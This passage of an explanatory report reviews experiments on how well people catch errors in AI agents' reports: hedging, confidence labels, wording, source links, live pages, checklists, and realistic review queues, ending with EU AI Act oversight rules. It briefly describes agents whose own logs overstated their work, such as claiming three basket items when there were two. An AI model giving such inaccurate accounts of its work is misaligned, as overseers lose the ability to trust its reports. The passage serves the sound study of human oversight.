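| AI with impersonal doubts | 88.7% | 40.1% | 2.03 |
| AI with first-person doubts | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.10 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on questions the AI had answered wrongly and did not fall on questions it had answered correctly. Their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Doubt expressed impersonally produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant.

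The doubts were placed at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They apparently worked by making people more careful. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no doubt attached, people in the group that saw first-person doubts on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any. This effect may not last, because a manager who sees "I'm not sure" on every second report, whatever its quality, has good reason to start ignoring it. Doubts that matched the agent's real error rate could help more, but testing that would take a different experiment.

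People were also less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person, so vendors have a reason to omit such statements. Even people who used the most cautious version handled wrong answers worse than people who had no AI.

Readers also tend to overestimate how often an answer is right when a report gives no sign of doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' confidence with that of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The readers' calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions it came mainly from overconfidence. A provider can therefore improve a model's calibration without helping the overseer if the report omits the model's confidence.

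Adding a confidence label is only a partial remedy. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, on gardening, physics or medicine. People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a sign of low confidence. That difference is tiny, given that one version of the sign put confidence at 85% or 30%. The researchers measured only impressions, so we don't know whether the labels would have changed what people did.

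Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. The word "confirmed" in the curl report could have led readers to make the same mistake. An agent can prevent it by writing "I think there's a 70% chance that the program underpays these shifts. Nobody has checked this."

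AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. An approval form that offers only "accept" and "reject" would make this worse, because a reviewer who is unsure would have no way to say so.

### Confident wording and length

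In the experiment by Park and colleagues, each chain of thought also came in one of three tones. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident one used phrases such as "without doubt". People noticed 50.4% of errors in hedged reasoning, 47.0% in neutral reasoning and 40.5% in confident reasoning. Their stated trust hardly changed, so asking them whether they trusted the system would not have revealed the effect. Removing words such as "clearly" and "definitely" from a report is therefore an easy precaution, though people missed about half the errors even in hedged reasoning.

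There is less evidence on length. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 64.5% of answers with the full chain of thought and 58.5% with the summary. Among people who said they already knew the answer, those who saw the summary judged more accurately than those who saw the full text (79.2% correct, compared with 63.6%). Among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, those who saw the summary judged less accurately (51.8%, compared with 61.7%). These subgroups are small, and a summary changes the content as well as the length. Nobody has shown that shorter text by itself leads to better decisions, so the justification for maintainers' requests for short reports is that they save time.

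### Does cheaper checking help?

Explanations might improve decisions more if they helped people check an answer instead of arguing for it. Fok and Weld, whom Palod and colleagues cite, make this case in *In search of verifiability* (2024). On this view, an explanation is useful if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. The payroll report would meet this standard if it linked to the saved output and the relevant contract clause, because the manager could read both in minutes, while repeating the agent's search might take her a day.

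In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, the plain AI answer did not make checking any easier. People who saw it took about a third longer than people without it and got fewer questions right. The answer also replaced checking, as 19.1% of people with it based their answers on their own web search, compared with 92.9% of people without the AI. According to a literature summary in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), people rely on AI more when checking its output takes more time or effort.

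Three trials gave people easier ways to check:

| Aid | People | Average time per task | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | 308 | 53 seconds without, 83 with | 21.8% without, 31.8% with |
| Live copies of the pages an agent used | 14 | 168 seconds without, 130 with | 60.7% without, 67.9% with |
| A checklist linked to the agent's record | 12 | 233 seconds without, 221 with | 54% without, 54% with |

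The first row shows results for wrong answers without an explanation, from the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and slightly more likely to accept right ones. People clicked on a source in only about 28% of cases, and some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When wrong answers came with sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit.

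In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested linked evidence for agents that browse the web. They first examined 96 recorded tasks and found that only a quarter of an agent's steps were needed to check its answer. Their system picks out the pages that matter, restores the filters and search terms the agent used, and highlights the relevant passage. For example, a user could see that an agent looking for a flat in Detroit had searched Highland Park, and correct the location on the spot. Each of the 14 participants checked four tasks with this system and four with only the agent's answer, ordinary links and the full list of steps.

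The live pages cut checking time by about 22% on the tasks people got right, but did not significantly improve accuracy. When the agent was wrong, people reached the right answer in 19 of 28 attempts with the live pages and 17 of 28 without them. Their confidence rose much more, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Since the system misses about one relevant page in seven, the extra confidence will sometimes be misplaced.

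The checklist comes from Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They split each task into its requirements and marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, with links to the agent's text and screenshots. They also listed the agent's assumptions, such as which breed of dog it had chosen. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged completed tasks with and without the checklist.

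People who correctly rejected a wrong result took 230 seconds on average with the checklist and 271 without it. But the published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong results in both cases. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist, at 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35, entirely because people mistakenly rejected fewer correct results. When people accepted a wrong result, their confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.64 without it.

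One likely reason is that the marks came from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two. Basing the marks on the actual contents of the basket, or on saved test results, would test the idea more fairly.

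Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a flowchart of the agent's steps. People found the fewest errors with this design, and those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. Participants also worried about sources the agent had never opened, which links to its record could not show.

Highlighting the doubtful parts of a report is another way to show reviewers what to check. Warren and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In another experiment, programmers finished faster when a tool highlighted the code they would probably need to edit. The second kind of highlight may be more useful because it shows people what to do next.

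A reviewer can also form a view before seeing the AI's answer. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, making people engage with the task first reduces overreliance but requires more effort from them. The manager could read the contract and note which rate applies after midnight before opening the agent's finding. That is reasonable for one payroll change. A maintainer with 70 reports a month would have to redo much of the agent's work, so this approach makes most sense for the few decisions that are hard to reverse.

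### From short tasks to long queues

Most of these participants did not know the subject, worked for under an hour and lost little if they were wrong. The experiments removed advantages that experts have, such as the payroll manager's knowledge of her company's contracts or a maintainer's ability to run the code. But the programmers and technology workers in the trials also missed about half of the errors, so general expertise is not enough.

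Professionals may also stop checking too early. In a study of 22 data analysts by Gu and colleagues, described in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, the analysts first looked at what the tool had done, and asked whether the result made sense only after something looked wrong. A tidy account of the procedure could keep such a reviewer from questioning the result.

Reviewers usually work under worse conditions than the trial participants did. Participants took two to four minutes to check one agent result, but the evaluation staff in Chicago who reviewed an agent's findings on medical scholars spent less than 20 seconds on each. A 40-second saving in a trial is therefore weak evidence of how an aid would affect their work. Errors are also rarer in many real review queues. In several experiments half of the answers were wrong, while security firms confirmed 94% of the Claude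 findings they reviewed. A reviewer who meets one false finding in twenty has less reason to look for errors. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after every review whether they had been right, whereas an overseer may find out months later or never.

None of these experiments took place during professionals' ordinary review work. An employer could run one there by mixing a few reports with known errors into the real ones, recording how many of the flawed reports reviewers approve, and withdrawing those reports before anyone acts on them. Comparing two report formats this way would show whether reviewers catch more errors with the better-looking format and how much time it adds.

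Such tests may soon have a legal use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Under a July 2026 amendment, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider that cites its explanations or checklists as proof of effective oversight would have a stronger case if it could also show how many planted errors the overseers caught.
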